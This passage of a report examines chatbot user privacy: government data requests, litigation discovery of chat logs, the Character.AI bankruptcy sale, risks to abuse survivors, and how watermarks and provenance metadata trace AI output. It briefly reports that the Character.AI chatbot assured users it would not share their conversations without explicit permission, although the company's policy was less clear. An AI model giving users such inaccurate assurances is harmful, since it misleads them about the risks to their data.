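The total grew more than twentyfold in two years. ChatGPT gained many users in that time, but police habits probably changed too. In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Pfefferkorn (2025) argued that companies that store user data can expect demands for it. She predicted that more agencies would approach OpenAI once they learned that it had useful data and would comply with valid demands.

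In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 65 per cent of non-content requests, 83 per cent of content requests and 10 per cent of emergency requests. The content rate may be highest because a judge has usually approved a warrant before OpenAI sees it. The emergency rate is based on only ten requests, so it could easily change. If the content rate stayed the same in the first half of 2026, OpenAI disclosed users' chats or files about 120 times in that period.

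Anthropic's numbers are much smaller. It received no requests in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received 20 requests for non-content data and provided some in seven cases. It also received two content requests, covering eight accounts, and provided data for both. The most recent report on Anthropic's website stops at December 2025. The company began asking some Claude users for passports four months later, so the report can't show whether governments have started to request them.

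Older technology companies receive far more requests. According to Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report*, police made 27,412 requests about users of its consumer services, such as Outlook.com and OneDrive, in the second half of 2025. That is almost 90 times OpenAI's total for the same period. Both companies disclosed some data in roughly two-thirds of cases, but Microsoft disclosed content in only 5 per cent of all cases, compared with 20 per cent for OpenAI. One possible reason is that police often ask an email company only who owns an address, but go to a chatbot company to read what a suspect typed.

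### What the totals leave out

OpenAI doesn't say in these reports which countries sent the requests, what crimes the police were investigating, or whether any of the targets were journalists or government critics. The Department of Homeland Security has sent social media companies subpoenas about its critics. If it had sent OpenAI 50 such subpoenas in early 2026, they would have been counted among the 620 non-content requests, and readers couldn't have told them apart from the rest.

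The reports also don't explain why OpenAI disclosed nothing in some cases. In late 2025 it gave no data in response to 78 non-content requests, but it may have refused them or found no matching account. Microsoft reports these outcomes separately. It rejected 21 per cent of requests and found no data for another 13 per cent. A dissident would want to know which explanation applied to OpenAI, because a company that has refused an improper demand may do so again, but one that only lacked a matching account may disclose data when a later request does match.

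Before 2014 companies couldn't publish anything about secret national-security demands, and Microsoft and others sued the government to win the right to report ranges. OpenAI reported 0 to 249 such demands for late 2025, affecting 0 to 249 accounts. It disclosed data about at most 392 accounts in response to ordinary requests in those months, so the secret demands may have added nothing or increased the total by more than half. Anthropic reports a range of 0 to 99 for all of 2024 and publishes these figures a year late. On that schedule, its range for 2026 will appear around the start of 2028.

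A few secret orders can also cover many people. In the first half of 2025, Microsoft was subject to fewer than 500 orders for content under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, but they affected at least 33,500 accounts. Microsoft warns that this overstates the number of people affected, since one person may have several accounts.

Some foreign demands are also hard to count. Under agreements with the United States, British and Australian authorities can send American companies certain orders about serious crime without going through an American court. Microsoft reports these orders separately, in ranges, and British law lets it report some of them only in bands of 500. OpenAI's reports don't list such orders separately.

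The biggest omission from OpenAI's request tables is the data it sends without waiting for a request. The tables exclude its referrals to police and its reports of child sexual abuse material, which American law requires companies to send to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a clearing house. OpenAI filed 126,597 reports of this material in the first half of 2026, about 160 for every government request it received. One user can be the subject of several reports. A report may include information about the user as well as the illegal content, and the center passes reports to the police. Somebody who read only the request tables would therefore greatly underestimate how much user data goes from OpenAI to the police.

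### Average users and targeted users

About 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week in late 2025, according to Pfefferkorn. If OpenAI disclosed data about 392 accounts over six months in response to ordinary requests, that was about one user in two million. Pfefferkorn found it remarkable that governments requested data so rarely. For someone who uses ChatGPT to plan meals and check her grammar, this is good evidence that the police won't read her chats soon.

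The low figure for all ChatGPT users is less reassuring for a dissident, because governments don't choose accounts at random. Suppose a government has a list of 200 exiles who criticise it. It sends OpenAI a demand about 50 of them and obtains data about 33. One in six of the exiles has lost their anonymity, but the figure for all ChatGPT users rises only from one in 2.0 million to one in 1.9 million.

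Once a government has requested someone's data, the share of requests that lead OpenAI to disclose data is more relevant to that person's risk than the number of users. But that share may not apply to someone targeted by a hostile government. Most of the requests probably came from police investigating ordinary crimes, and OpenAI may refuse hostile governments more often. A hostile government that expects a refusal may not ask at all.

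The risk also depends on how long a chat is kept. A chat that OpenAI keeps for ten years could be requested in any of 20 of these half-yearly periods, and the number of requests more than doubled between the last two periods OpenAI reported. It can't keep growing at that rate for long, but Microsoft's 27,412 requests suggest that it could grow much more.

### The first known warrant for prompts

The 2025 warrant requiring OpenAI to identify whose account had produced certain prompts arose from an online chat between an undercover agent and a man who ran several child-abuse websites. The agent worked for Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of the US Department of Homeland Security. The man mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and the answers he had received.

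*DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025) revealed the case in October, after a court in Maine unsealed the warrant. Besides the man's name and address, the agents wanted his payment data and his other conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI apparently answered with a spreadsheet, but its contents are not public.

Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* pointed out that the prompts that identified the user seemed to have nothing to do with his alleged crimes. So a harmless prompt can give a user away if it is unusual enough. An activist who posts under a false name might share a funny poem that ChatGPT wrote about her cat. If the police could persuade a judge that she had committed a crime, they could ask OpenAI who had requested the poem.

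This warrant was the first to become public, but OpenAI had already complied with requests for content, including 16 in 2024 alone, according to its reports. Courts often seal warrants while an investigation continues, so outsiders may learn about a demand years later or never. Damien Diggs, a former US attorney quoted in Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025), expects "a lot more warrants" of this kind.

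Pfefferkorn says users still don't know whether OpenAI can search every account for a phrase, how far back such a search could go, or whether OpenAI would fight a warrant that targeted prompts about a protest, an abortion or someone's immigration status. OpenAI might also have to decide whether to challenge a gag order that stopped it from warning the user. She suggests that OpenAI could change its systems so that it can't run such searches, as Google did with location data. But investigators would then lose a way to find people like the man in Maine.

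### Chats in the *New York Times* lawsuit

Lawyers in the copyright litigation against OpenAI have won access to far more chats than the police have. The case combines 16 lawsuits by newspapers, authors and others (National Law Review, 2026). The plaintiffs want to see how people use ChatGPT and how often it repeats their work. On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Magistrate Judge Wang's order that OpenAI hand over a sample of 20 million conversations.

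The judges rejected OpenAI's offer to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. They reasoned that even unrelated chats might help to show whether OpenAI had made fair use of the plaintiffs' articles. A woman's questions about her divorce could therefore go to a newspaper's lawyers even if she never mentioned a newspaper.

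The court considered users' privacy and relied on three safeguards, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI held, OpenAI would de-identify the conversations, and a protective order limited what the lawyers could do with them.

The first safeguard is weaker than it sounds for people who use ChatGPT a lot. If OpenAI drew the 20 million conversations at random from 20 billion, each conversation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included. Someone with 1,000 stored conversations would then have had about a 63 per cent chance that the lawyers received at least one.

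De-identification and the protective order do more to protect her. The newspapers' lawyers have no reason to find out who she is, and they could face serious penalties for passing her chats to anyone else. But removing names doesn't always make a story anonymous. If she wrote that her husband was the only vet on a small island, anyone who knew the island could identify them both. The copies also give thieves another place to steal her chats from.

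In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing copyrighted books and articles. This order and the earlier one cover 108 million logs in total. By comparison, governments obtained content from 84 OpenAI accounts in the second half of 2025.

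OpenAI's duty in the same case to save deleted chats has ended, but the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required it to keep those it had already set aside. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports an exception for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. So if an American and a German both deleted a conversation in July 2025, OpenAI had to keep only the American's copy after the deal. A prosecutor could seek a warrant for that copy.

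### Breaches

Nobody can count how often thieves obtain chat records, because they don't file requests. A company may not notice that someone has copied its data, and even when it does, it may not know exactly what they took.

The closest warning about the risk to identity documents is a breach involving Discord, a messaging platform popular with gamers. In October 2025, Discord disclosed that hackers had broken into a customer-service contractor and may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. The users had sent them in to appeal after Discord decided they were too young. The number of users affected is almost 180 times the number of accounts on which OpenAI gave governments data in the second half of 2025.

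Discord had asked for ID mainly from people who disputed its decision about their age, but a contractor still ended up with tens of thousands of documents. Chatbot companies also use outside firms to check ID, and both OpenAI and Anthropic use Persona. A specialist may protect documents better than a customer-service office, but it also collects them from many companies' users, so a thief could take more. Deleting each image as soon as the check ends would leave much less to steal.

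In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot company, had left a database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it. Nobody has shown that a government used either the DeepSeek chats or the Discord documents to find a dissident.

### The sale of Character.AI

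A company can also lose control of its users' chats by going bankrupt. Character.AI let people talk for weeks or months with fictional characters, some of which posed as therapists or doctors, and stored every exchange. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. After Disney hired the chief executive and bought some of the assets, user data was the main thing left to sell to repay creditors, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Long, emotional conversations are useful for training other chatbots.

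Many Character.AI users would not have expected that their chats might be sold. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a Justice Department filing, which says the chatbot told people who asked that it wouldn't share their conversations without their "explicit permission". The company's privacy policy was less clear, and the department thought it might allow the sale of at least some chats. The department asked the court to appoint an ombudsman to advise on what the company could sell.

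The leading bidder in the Character.AI sale was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company registered in Delaware on 13 November 2026. Character.AI chose its offer as the starting point for the auction the next day. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the deal needed a court order to transfer users' chats without asking for their consent again. The existing privacy promises would end when the sale closed. By 18 November, Oregon's attorney general had secured a court-appointed monitor to review the sale, according to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026).

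Five days later, 42 attorneys general filed a joint objection, which the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) summarises. The sale covered the chats of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could resell the chats. The attorneys general also complained that the contract named no parent company or investors. The contract allowed foreign investors, and only Character.AI would learn their names.

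A foreign intelligence service that could never get a warrant for an exile's chats could gain access to all users' chats by investing in a company like the bidder, though no evidence connects a government to this bidder. The attorneys general also objected that each chat came with the user's profile and IP address, so the new owner could identify people fairly easily.

The package included risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. A company might create such scores to identify users who are thinking about suicide and direct them to help. A buyer can use the same scores to find the most vulnerable users without reading their chats.

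On 2 December, Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. The price, which includes the brand, the apps and the AI models, is less than $2 for each adult American account. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer, and said the new owner would keep the service running and users would keep their characters and chat histories. It also said the sale would exclude the accounts and data of users under 18, which met one of the states' demands but may not protect teenagers who lied about their age when they signed up.

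The court has not yet approved the sale, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December. Character.AI's defence is partly reasonable, because many users would be upset to lose a character they had talked to for a year, but the company could ask each adult whether to transfer or delete their chats. Creditors would probably get less money, since some people would choose deletion and many would never reply. TechSpot expects the ruling to matter to other AI start-ups, many of which hold large stores of conversations and are losing money.

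### What a useful transparency report would contain

Several companies publish more detail about requests than OpenAI does. Cloudflare's *Transparency Report* separates administrative subpoenas from those in criminal cases, and counts demands from foreign governments and private litigants. Apple also counts requests from private parties in the United States, whereas OpenAI's half-yearly reports leave out civil subpoenas, including any from a spouse in a family dispute. Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, describes some of the government requests for which it provided no information. Anthropic counts preservation requests, and in late 2025 it received seven, covering 29 accounts. A chatbot company could publish all of these details, along with a few that are particularly important for chats.

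| What the provider would publish | What a user at risk could learn |
|---|---|
| Requests and disclosures by country | Whether her government asks for data, and how often it gets it |
| Type of legal demand, with administrative subpoenas separate | How many demands a judge had approved |
| Alleged offence, in broad groups | Whether governments use laws against dissent or "false news" to get chats |
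| Outcome: refused, narrowed, no data found or disclosed | Whether the provider resists improper demands |
| Number of users warned before disclosure | Whether she would have time to go to court |
| Searches for an unknown user by prompt, and accounts identified | Whether one demand can expose many people |
| Age of the oldest chat disclosed | Whether deleting old chats would have helped |
| Disclosures of passports and selfies | Whether governments make use of identity checks |
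| Civil demands and preservation requests | Whether private litigants want chats, and how often police freeze them first |
| The provider's own reports to police, by country | Whether her words could reach her government without a request |
| Breaches, court-ordered transfers and sales | How many chats left by other routes |

Police could reasonably object that if a provider reported a single request from a small country, a suspect there might guess that it was about him. The provider could avoid this by waiting a year to report the request or by grouping small countries together, although a dissident in one of those countries would then learn less. It would still have to report the number of national-security demands as a range.

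A table of requests cannot easily show how many targets were critics of a government, because an official who wants to punish a journalist will write "fraud" or "terrorism" on the form, and the provider may not know who she is. An independent auditor who knows the country could read a random sample of requests and look into the people they named. If an auditor checked 200 of OpenAI's 794 requests this way and found no critics, the share among all 794 would probably be below about 1.5 per cent. That would reassure most users, but up to about a dozen requests in six months could still have targeted dissidents.

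## Risks to people living with or fleeing an abuser

A husband who secretly uses his wife's phone makes no demand for her data, so his access can't be counted in any transparency report. To the provider, he looks like the usual customer on the usual phone.

The University of Maryland's profile of the researcher Julio Poveda, *Protecting Abuse Survivors from the Intimate Adversary in the Age of AI*, contrasts the "intimate adversary" with a distant, faceless hacker. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (2020) explains that the people closest to us know the answers to our security questions, can reach our devices and may be able to force us to unlock them. An abuser may also pay for the account, and may face his victim in court if the couple separates.

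Many users are survivors of abuse. *For Technologists*, published by the American charity National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV), cites research finding that intimate partner violence has affected two in five women and one in four men in the United States.

### Lessons from phones and accounts

Most of what researchers know about how abusers use technology comes from phones, email and social media. Cornell Tech in New York runs a clinic where trained volunteers check survivors' devices and accounts. Nicola Dell, a computer scientist there, studies attackers who use what they know about their victims to get past security measures, according to Science News' *How Computer Science Can Help Abuse Survivors* (2026).

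*A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), by Diana Freed, Dell and colleagues, drew on 39 survivors and 50 professionals who work with them. Many of the attacks they described took little technical skill. The abuser signed in with a password he knew and used the ordinary menus, so security software designed to detect break-ins had little to detect. In 2019 Sam Havron and colleagues reported that consultations with 44 survivors had uncovered compromised accounts, settings that an abuser could exploit and possible spyware. A later Cornell study used eight months of data and interviews with volunteers and experts to examine how hard it is to advise survivors safely (SoS-VO's *Computer Security Researchers Aim To Prevent Tech Abuse*).

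The participants in these studies had already sought help or worked with people who had, so the studies can't show how common such abuse is in the whole population. The same limit applies to an older figure from Refuge, the UK's largest specialist domestic abuse organisation, that 72 per cent of the people using its services reported technology-related abuse. The research is still good evidence of how abusers get into accounts, which is relevant to chatbots because their accounts also have passwords and menus, but it doesn't show how often abusers read chatbot conversations.

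### Research on chatbots

Survivors have good reasons to ask a chatbot for help. Butterby and Lombard (2024) point out that a woman can type a question when her abuser would overhear a phone call. Survivors also have few specialists to ask. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, knew of only three tech abuse clinics in the United States.

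Prakash and colleagues put 193 questions from earlier research and online forums to four chatbots: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, and two services built for survivors, Ruth and Aimee. Experts judged 81 per cent of the answers ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and found that 60 per cent left out critical safety warnings. Some answers about phone spyware recommended a VPN, which hides a user's internet address but doesn't stop software already on the phone. The researchers also surveyed 114 survivors, some of whom worried that the advice ignored how an abuser might react.

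Newer models have replaced both general-purpose models in the study, so its error rates may be out of date. The study also tested only single answers, whereas a survivor in a real conversation could explain that her husband checks her phone every night. Refuge has given a similar warning, according to Worldcrunch. Its tests in spring 2025 found that some chatbots gave survivors inappropriate advice, such as standing up to the abuser.

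A chatbot designed for survivors is not necessarily more private than a general-purpose one. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) cites a review by Poveda and colleagues, which found that 16 of 36 chatbots built to address domestic violence had no privacy policy.

### Chat history and memory

An abuser who shares a device with the victim can look through the list of past chats. D'Rosario (2025), in *AI's Next Safety Test*, complained that somebody who asks ChatGPT how to leave safely may find the question saved in a visible sidebar. He wanted a quick-exit button like those on many domestic violence websites, which switch to a harmless page such as a weather forecast, and he wanted providers to detect and hide dangerous conversations. Hiding them could protect a user whose abuser glances at the screen, but the provider would have to classify that user as someone in danger at home, and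 the classification might itself become a sensitive record.

OpenAI has since added a feature that lets her hide chats herself. Its *ChatGPT release notes* describe locked chats, introduced on 20 October 2026, which disappear from the ordinary history and search and open with a four-digit PIN or the device's authentication. A husband who knows her phone's passcode may therefore be able to open them, and one who knows that locked chats exist can demand the PIN.

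ChatGPT's memory, which is easier to overlook, can save details from one chat and use them in another. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat may leave a saved memory behind, and locking a chat doesn't remove what ChatGPT had already remembered. An abuser who opens a survivor's account can ask ChatGPT what it remembers about her. He might also learn something by accident, for example if he asks for weekend plans and the answer reflects her search for a flat in another town.

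The security history that OpenAI added in September can help her. It lists recent sign-ins with times, devices and approximate locations, so she may see that somebody opened her account from his office. But if she moves out and he still has the password, the same list may show him roughly where she went. An American subscriber can also connect her credit report and get alerts about changes such as a new address, which an abuser who still has access to the account might also see.

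Some households share one login. In *A request for a family plan feature in ChatGPT*, a user asking OpenAI for separate family profiles compared this to keeping a shared diary on the kitchen table. If the account belongs to an abusive husband, he can read his wife's conversations without having to break into anything.

Survivor organisations advise caution even before any of these settings apply. NNEDV's *The Safety Net Survivor's Guide to AI* warns that most AI tools quietly store what people tell them. Wong (2026) says in training slides for Tech Safety Canada that "AI chats are not confidential". Refuge asks survivors to contact its helpline on a trusted device. Using a trusted device is probably the most useful precaution, since no chatbot setting can stop spyware from recording the screen.

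### Family controls and trusted contacts

A parent can link a teenager's ChatGPT account to their own. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* says the parent can't read the teenager's chats but can switch features off and set hours when ChatGPT won't work. Either can end the link, but OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager does. That notification could be dangerous for a 15-year-old who has moved out with her mother and wants to cut off her father's control.

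The parent also receives an alert if reviewers see signs of serious self-harm, or if OpenAI bans the teenager's account over conversations about violence. Suppose a boy writes that he wants to kill his father, who beats him, and OpenAI bans the account. If the father is the linked parent, OpenAI tells him about the ban. He won't see the messages, but he may guess what they were about.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional feature that lets adults choose a trusted contact, who has to accept. If automated systems detect a serious suicide concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, and trained staff then review the conversation. The sample alert in OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* names the user and says only that suicide came up in a worrying way. OpenAI doesn't send any of the conversation.

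These limits protect her well if she chose her sister. But many people would choose their husband, perhaps years before they were afraid of him, and an abuser who controls her phone could nominate himself. He would then learn from an alert that she is desperate, and he might show the alert to a family court as evidence that she is an unfit mother. She can remove him in the settings, but only if she remembers that he is listed.

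### Divorce and custody

A woman who confides in an advocate at a shelter has more legal protection than one who confides in ChatGPT. *For Survivors Using Chatbots, 'Delete' Doesn't Always Mean Deleted* (Torek, 2025) explains that American law forbids federally funded victim services from sharing identifying information without the survivor's informed, written consent. That rule usually doesn't cover commercial chatbots, and attorney-client privilege is unlikely to protect conversations with them.

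Torek, who works on technology safety at NNEDV, wrote while the court order required OpenAI to preserve deleted chats. That requirement has ended, but her wider concern still applies because lawyers already use digital evidence to attack a parent's credibility or fitness. A mother may have asked ChatGPT whether she was a bad parent, or how far she could move with her son before his father could object. A hostile lawyer could present the first question as a confession and the second as a plan to abduct the child.

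An abusive husband can try to get his wife's chats from OpenAI with a civil subpoena. OpenAI may be unable to find her account from a name, phone number or IP address, so he may need to supply an identifier such as the email address she used, which a husband often knows. If she opened a new account under an address he has never seen, he would have more trouble identifying it to OpenAI.

American courts have read the Stored Communications Act as forbidding email companies to give the contents of messages to private litigants without the user's consent. If the Act covers chatbots, as Pfefferkorn argues, OpenAI would also have to refuse an abuser's subpoena for a survivor's conversations. But the Act lets companies give account records, including IP addresses, to private parties, so the survivor may need a court to block a subpoena for those records.

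An abuser can also demand the chats directly from the survivor. In American civil cases, each side can usually require the other to produce relevant documents. *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence* (Malkin, 2026) notes that these can include saved chats. OpenAI's policy is to object when a litigant requests a user's chats without first seeking them from that user, so its objection may only send the abuser back to the survivor. Once she expects a court case, deleting the chats may get her into trouble for destroying evidence, even if she does it because she is afraid he will find them. She needs a lawyer's advice at that point, and she can ask the judge to limit what he sees.

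Malkin's examples come from criminal cases and the *New York Times* suit, not from family courts. The risk in custody disputes is so far mainly inferred from how lawyers use texts and emails, though it could arise without a new kind of legal demand.

### When the abuser is a police officer

A police officer who abuses his wife can read her phone at home and may be able to use official powers against her at work. In 2016 the Associated Press found more than 325 cases over three years in which American police employees lost their jobs, resigned or were suspended after misusing confidential databases, in some cases to look up former partners.

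An abusive police officer would find it harder to exploit a chatbot company than a police database, because he can't search the company's records himself. He would need to deceive a judge to get a warrant for his wife's chats. He could invent an emergency instead, but OpenAI seldom disclosed data in response to emergency requests in late 2025. A subpoena for her account details is a greater danger, because the company may have no way to tell that the officer named on it is her husband.

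When the abuser is a police officer, the provider might also contact his colleagues on its own initiative. If a reviewer mistakes the survivor's anger at him for a threat, the report may go to the department where he works. Before reporting a threat within a family, a provider could check whether the chats mention that the other person is a police officer and, if so, report to a different agency.

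### Identity checks

Many abusers take their victims' documents. If an AI provider asks one of these victims for her passport, her abuser can decide whether she uses its chatbot. Even after she leaves him, she may have to wait for a replacement, because Anthropic rejects the photocopies and temporary papers she is most likely to have in the meantime. The identity check also requires a phone, and he may be monitoring hers.

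If a woman has changed her name to hide from an abuser and her only valid document shows the old name, using it links her old identity to the account she opened for her new life. Her driving licence may also show her address. Most American states run programmes that give people in danger a substitute postal address, but a licence issued before she joined may still show the real one. A passport usually reveals less, so a provider that accepts both should tell her so, and let her cover her address if the provider doesn't need it.

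Her husband can't simply ask Persona for the scan, but if her address leaked, she might have to move again.

Identity checks can also protect a survivor. If an abuser holds her passport, a live selfie makes it harder for him to open an account in her name. If he changes her password, a company that has already verified her can more easily confirm that the account is hers. But experience in banking suggests that these benefits are limited. Banks verify their customers, yet *Shortchanged* (2024), a study of partner financial abuse in consumer complaints, cites earlier research on abusers who attacked survivors' credit accounts and shared banking. Checking a woman's identity when she opens an account doesn't stop someone who later signs in with her password.

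A provider could offer a survivor another way to pass the check, such as a confirmation from a shelter. The shelter would need her written consent. The provider should keep only the fact that she passed, because a record that a shelter vouched for her would help her abuser find her.

### When records help survivors

A woman who described each assault to a chatbot on the evening it happened may have a dated account that supports her evidence in court. But she has to keep the chats where her abuser may find them. A copy is usually safer at an advocate's office.

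Researchers are also working on ways to prove that a partner has accessed someone's phone. *Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* (2025) tests whether it is feasible for the phone itself to detect when someone other than its owner is using it, and whether that person is reading private content, impersonating the owner or changing settings. The owner would then have evidence without sending a log to a company. The partner might still find the software and delete it, or punish the owner for installing it.

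An abuser's chats can do more to help a survivor than her own chats can. OpenAI's report about Darren Zhou showed police how far he might go. *Invisible No More* (2026), a report from researchers at Durham and Swansea universities, examines how chatbots are reshaping violence against women. It found that chatbots can help abusers stalk and harass their victims and evade the police, according to CARE's *AI Chatbots can help abusers harass women, warns Refuge* (2026). Of the 193 questions that Prakash and colleagues sampled, 54 looked as if they might come from abusers. One person on a forum, for example, wanted spyware that worked properly on a recent iPhone.

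A classifier has to distinguish an abuser from a woman who asks how spyware gets onto an iPhone because she thinks it's on hers. It may also be less likely to flag abuse when the target is a partner. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) tests whether chatbots are more permissive when a user describes the target as an intimate partner instead of a stranger. If they are, and monitoring systems share the bias, those systems will be weakest in the cases where survivors most need them.

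Shared accounts make mistakes more likely. If a man uses his wife's login to ask how to track a phone, a reviewer may conclude that she is the stalker. Banning her would take away her chatbot and leave him free to open his own account.

### An invented case

Suppose a woman named Elena lives with her husband, Mark. They share a laptop, he pays the internet bill, and he knows her email password. She asks ChatGPT how to leave with her son without Mark finding out, and mentions that her sister lives in Leeds. The traces this leaves depend on how she uses ChatGPT.

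| How Elena asks | What Mark can find on the laptop | What the provider holds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, history on | The whole conversation, and perhaps a memory about Leeds | The conversation until she deletes it and usually up to 30 days more, plus her account details |
| Temporary chat | A visit to ChatGPT in the browser history, but no saved conversation | A copy for up to 30 days, plus her account details |
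| No account | A visit to ChatGPT in the browser history | Her words and IP address, but no account name or email address |
| Verified account | The same as for an ordinary or temporary chat, whichever she used | The same as for that chat, plus proof of her identity, which a vendor may hold |

The temporary chat protects her fairly well from Mark, provided she closes it and doesn't save it. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says that saving it turns it into a regular chat. On a work account, her employer might also have access to the 30-day copy. Chatting without an account does less to protect her from Mark, but it leaves the provider with less information that could identify her. The police could still trace the IP address to the household's internet bill, which is in Mark's name.

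Elena then has to decide what to delete from her browser history. The National Domestic Violence Hotline's *How to Clear Search History and Other Tech-Safety Tips* suggests that some people may be better off deleting only the pages they don't want an abuser to see. If she deletes everything, Mark may wonder why the history is empty.

Three weeks later she moves to Leeds with her son. If her account stays signed in on the old laptop, Mark can read whatever she saves next. Changing the password before she left might have alerted him. Once she has left, she can sign out on all devices, or open a new account with a new email address on a device he has never touched. If Mark starts a custody case two months after her temporary chat, OpenAI will probably have deleted its copy. If she had used an ordinary chat and kept it, his lawyer could ask her for it.

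### Protection from a partner and from a state

A warrant requirement would give Elena some protection from the police, but Mark can read her chats by opening the laptop. Encrypting them on the provider's servers wouldn't stop him either, because her app has to show her the conversation in readable form. A VPN can hide her location from the provider, and an anonymous credential can hide her name, but neither stops somebody sitting beside her from reading the screen. A model that runs at home may leave its chats on the computer she shares with Mark.

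A PIN or a quick-exit button may be enough to stop Mark from seeing a chat, but OpenAI still has its copy, and an investigator with a warrant can ask for it. The stricter sign-in settings described in OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* remove account recovery by email, which helps if Mark knows her email password. They don't affect what OpenAI must give a court, and she could lose the account if he takes her recovery keys.

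Deleting a chat helps protect it from both an abuser who opens the account and a subpoena to OpenAI. The chat disappears from the account view immediately, but OpenAI can take weeks to erase it from its systems. The immediate removal matters far more to a woman whose abusive husband comes home that evening, while a dissident who expects a subpoena next week has more reason to worry about the delay.

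## Tracing AI output back to its author

Deleting a chat has no effect on anything the user has already published from it. Suppose a dissident asks a chatbot to draft a leaflet, deletes the conversation and pins up copies of the leaflet at bus stops. The police can still try to identify her from its wording.

Police investigating a leaflet might learn that AI wrote it, which company's model wrote it, or which account asked for it. Only the account leads directly to a person. But if the police learn that the model was Claude, they know which company to send a warrant to. In a town where few people use Claude, they may also have a short list of suspects. Most marks used on AI output today show that AI was involved, and often which company's. The link to an account is usually in the provider's logs.

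### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one word at a time, and it often has several good candidates. After "The weather today was cold and", either "overcast" or "grey" will do, so the model leaves the choice to a random number. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude's watermark replaces that random number with one calculated from a secret key. The method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. In simplified form, it works like this:

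1. The model draws two candidates for the next word in the usual way, say "overcast" and "grey".
2. Software combines the key, the last few words and each candidate to give each candidate a score of 0 or 1. To anyone without the key, the scores look like coin tosses.
3. The model writes the candidate with the higher score, or picks at random if they tie.
4. Later, somebody with the key recalculates the score of every word in a text and counts the 1s.

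A human writer, who doesn't know the key, picks a word that scores 1 about half the time. The model does so about three-quarters of the time, because it picks a 0 only when both candidates score 0. Over 200 choices, a human text should contain about 100 ones and a watermarked text about 150. The chance of a human text reaching 150 is less than one in a trillion.

Over 20 choices, the expected counts are 10 and 15, but about one human text in 50 will reach 15 by chance, so the method works badly on short passages. It also works badly on facts and computer code, where often only one word is right. In Anthropic's example, the word after "Newton's *Principia*" has to be "Mathematica".

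Anthropic says that nothing in the watermark or its key can reveal the user, their organisation or the chat, but this is a design choice. A provider could give every account its own key and trace a leaflet to an account by testing the text against each key. Suppose the leaflet contains 200 watermarked word choices, and a wrong key matches each one half the time. Even with 100 million accounts, the chance that any wrong key would match at least 150 of them is less than one in 20,000.

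### How signed metadata works

Images, video and audio files can carry metadata, which is information stored alongside the picture or sound. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes an open standard for metadata about where a file came from. When an image generator follows the standard:

1. It lists some facts about the image, such as that an AI model made it.
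2. It calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the image, and adds that to the list.
3. It signs the list with a private key and attaches a certificate that shows whose key it is. The signed bundle is called a manifest.
4. A viewer's software checks the signature and recalculates the hash. If either fails to match, somebody has changed the image or the list.
5. If the user edits the image in another compatible program, that program can add a manifest of its own, so the file builds up a history.

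Cameras use the standard too, so a photographer can publish provenance data without using AI. Leica's M11-P was the first consumer camera to include the standard, in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

Anthropic's manifests record only that Claude was involved in making a file, but the standard also allows them to include a creator's name or the place where she took a photograph.

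Screenshots and most uploads strip out manifests. In *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would also put an invisible SynthID watermark in the pixels of its images. The watermark holds less information than a manifest but survives more handling. OpenAI extended the watermarking to audio in July.

### Matching a leaflet to the logs

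A provider that still has the conversation can trace its own output without a watermark. If the police give it a leaflet, its software can search stored answers for the same wording, and an employee can look up the account behind the match. A few sentences are usually enough. A paragraph with 40 points at which the model could have chosen either of two words has about a trillion possible versions, so two users are very unlikely to have received the same one.

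A provider can check whether it generated an image by calculating a fingerprint that changes little when someone resizes or compresses the picture, and comparing it with the fingerprints of images it has generated. A fingerprint takes up far less space than the image, so a provider could delete a user's picture, keep the fingerprint, and recognise the picture years later. If it had stored the account number with the fingerprint, it could also identify the account.

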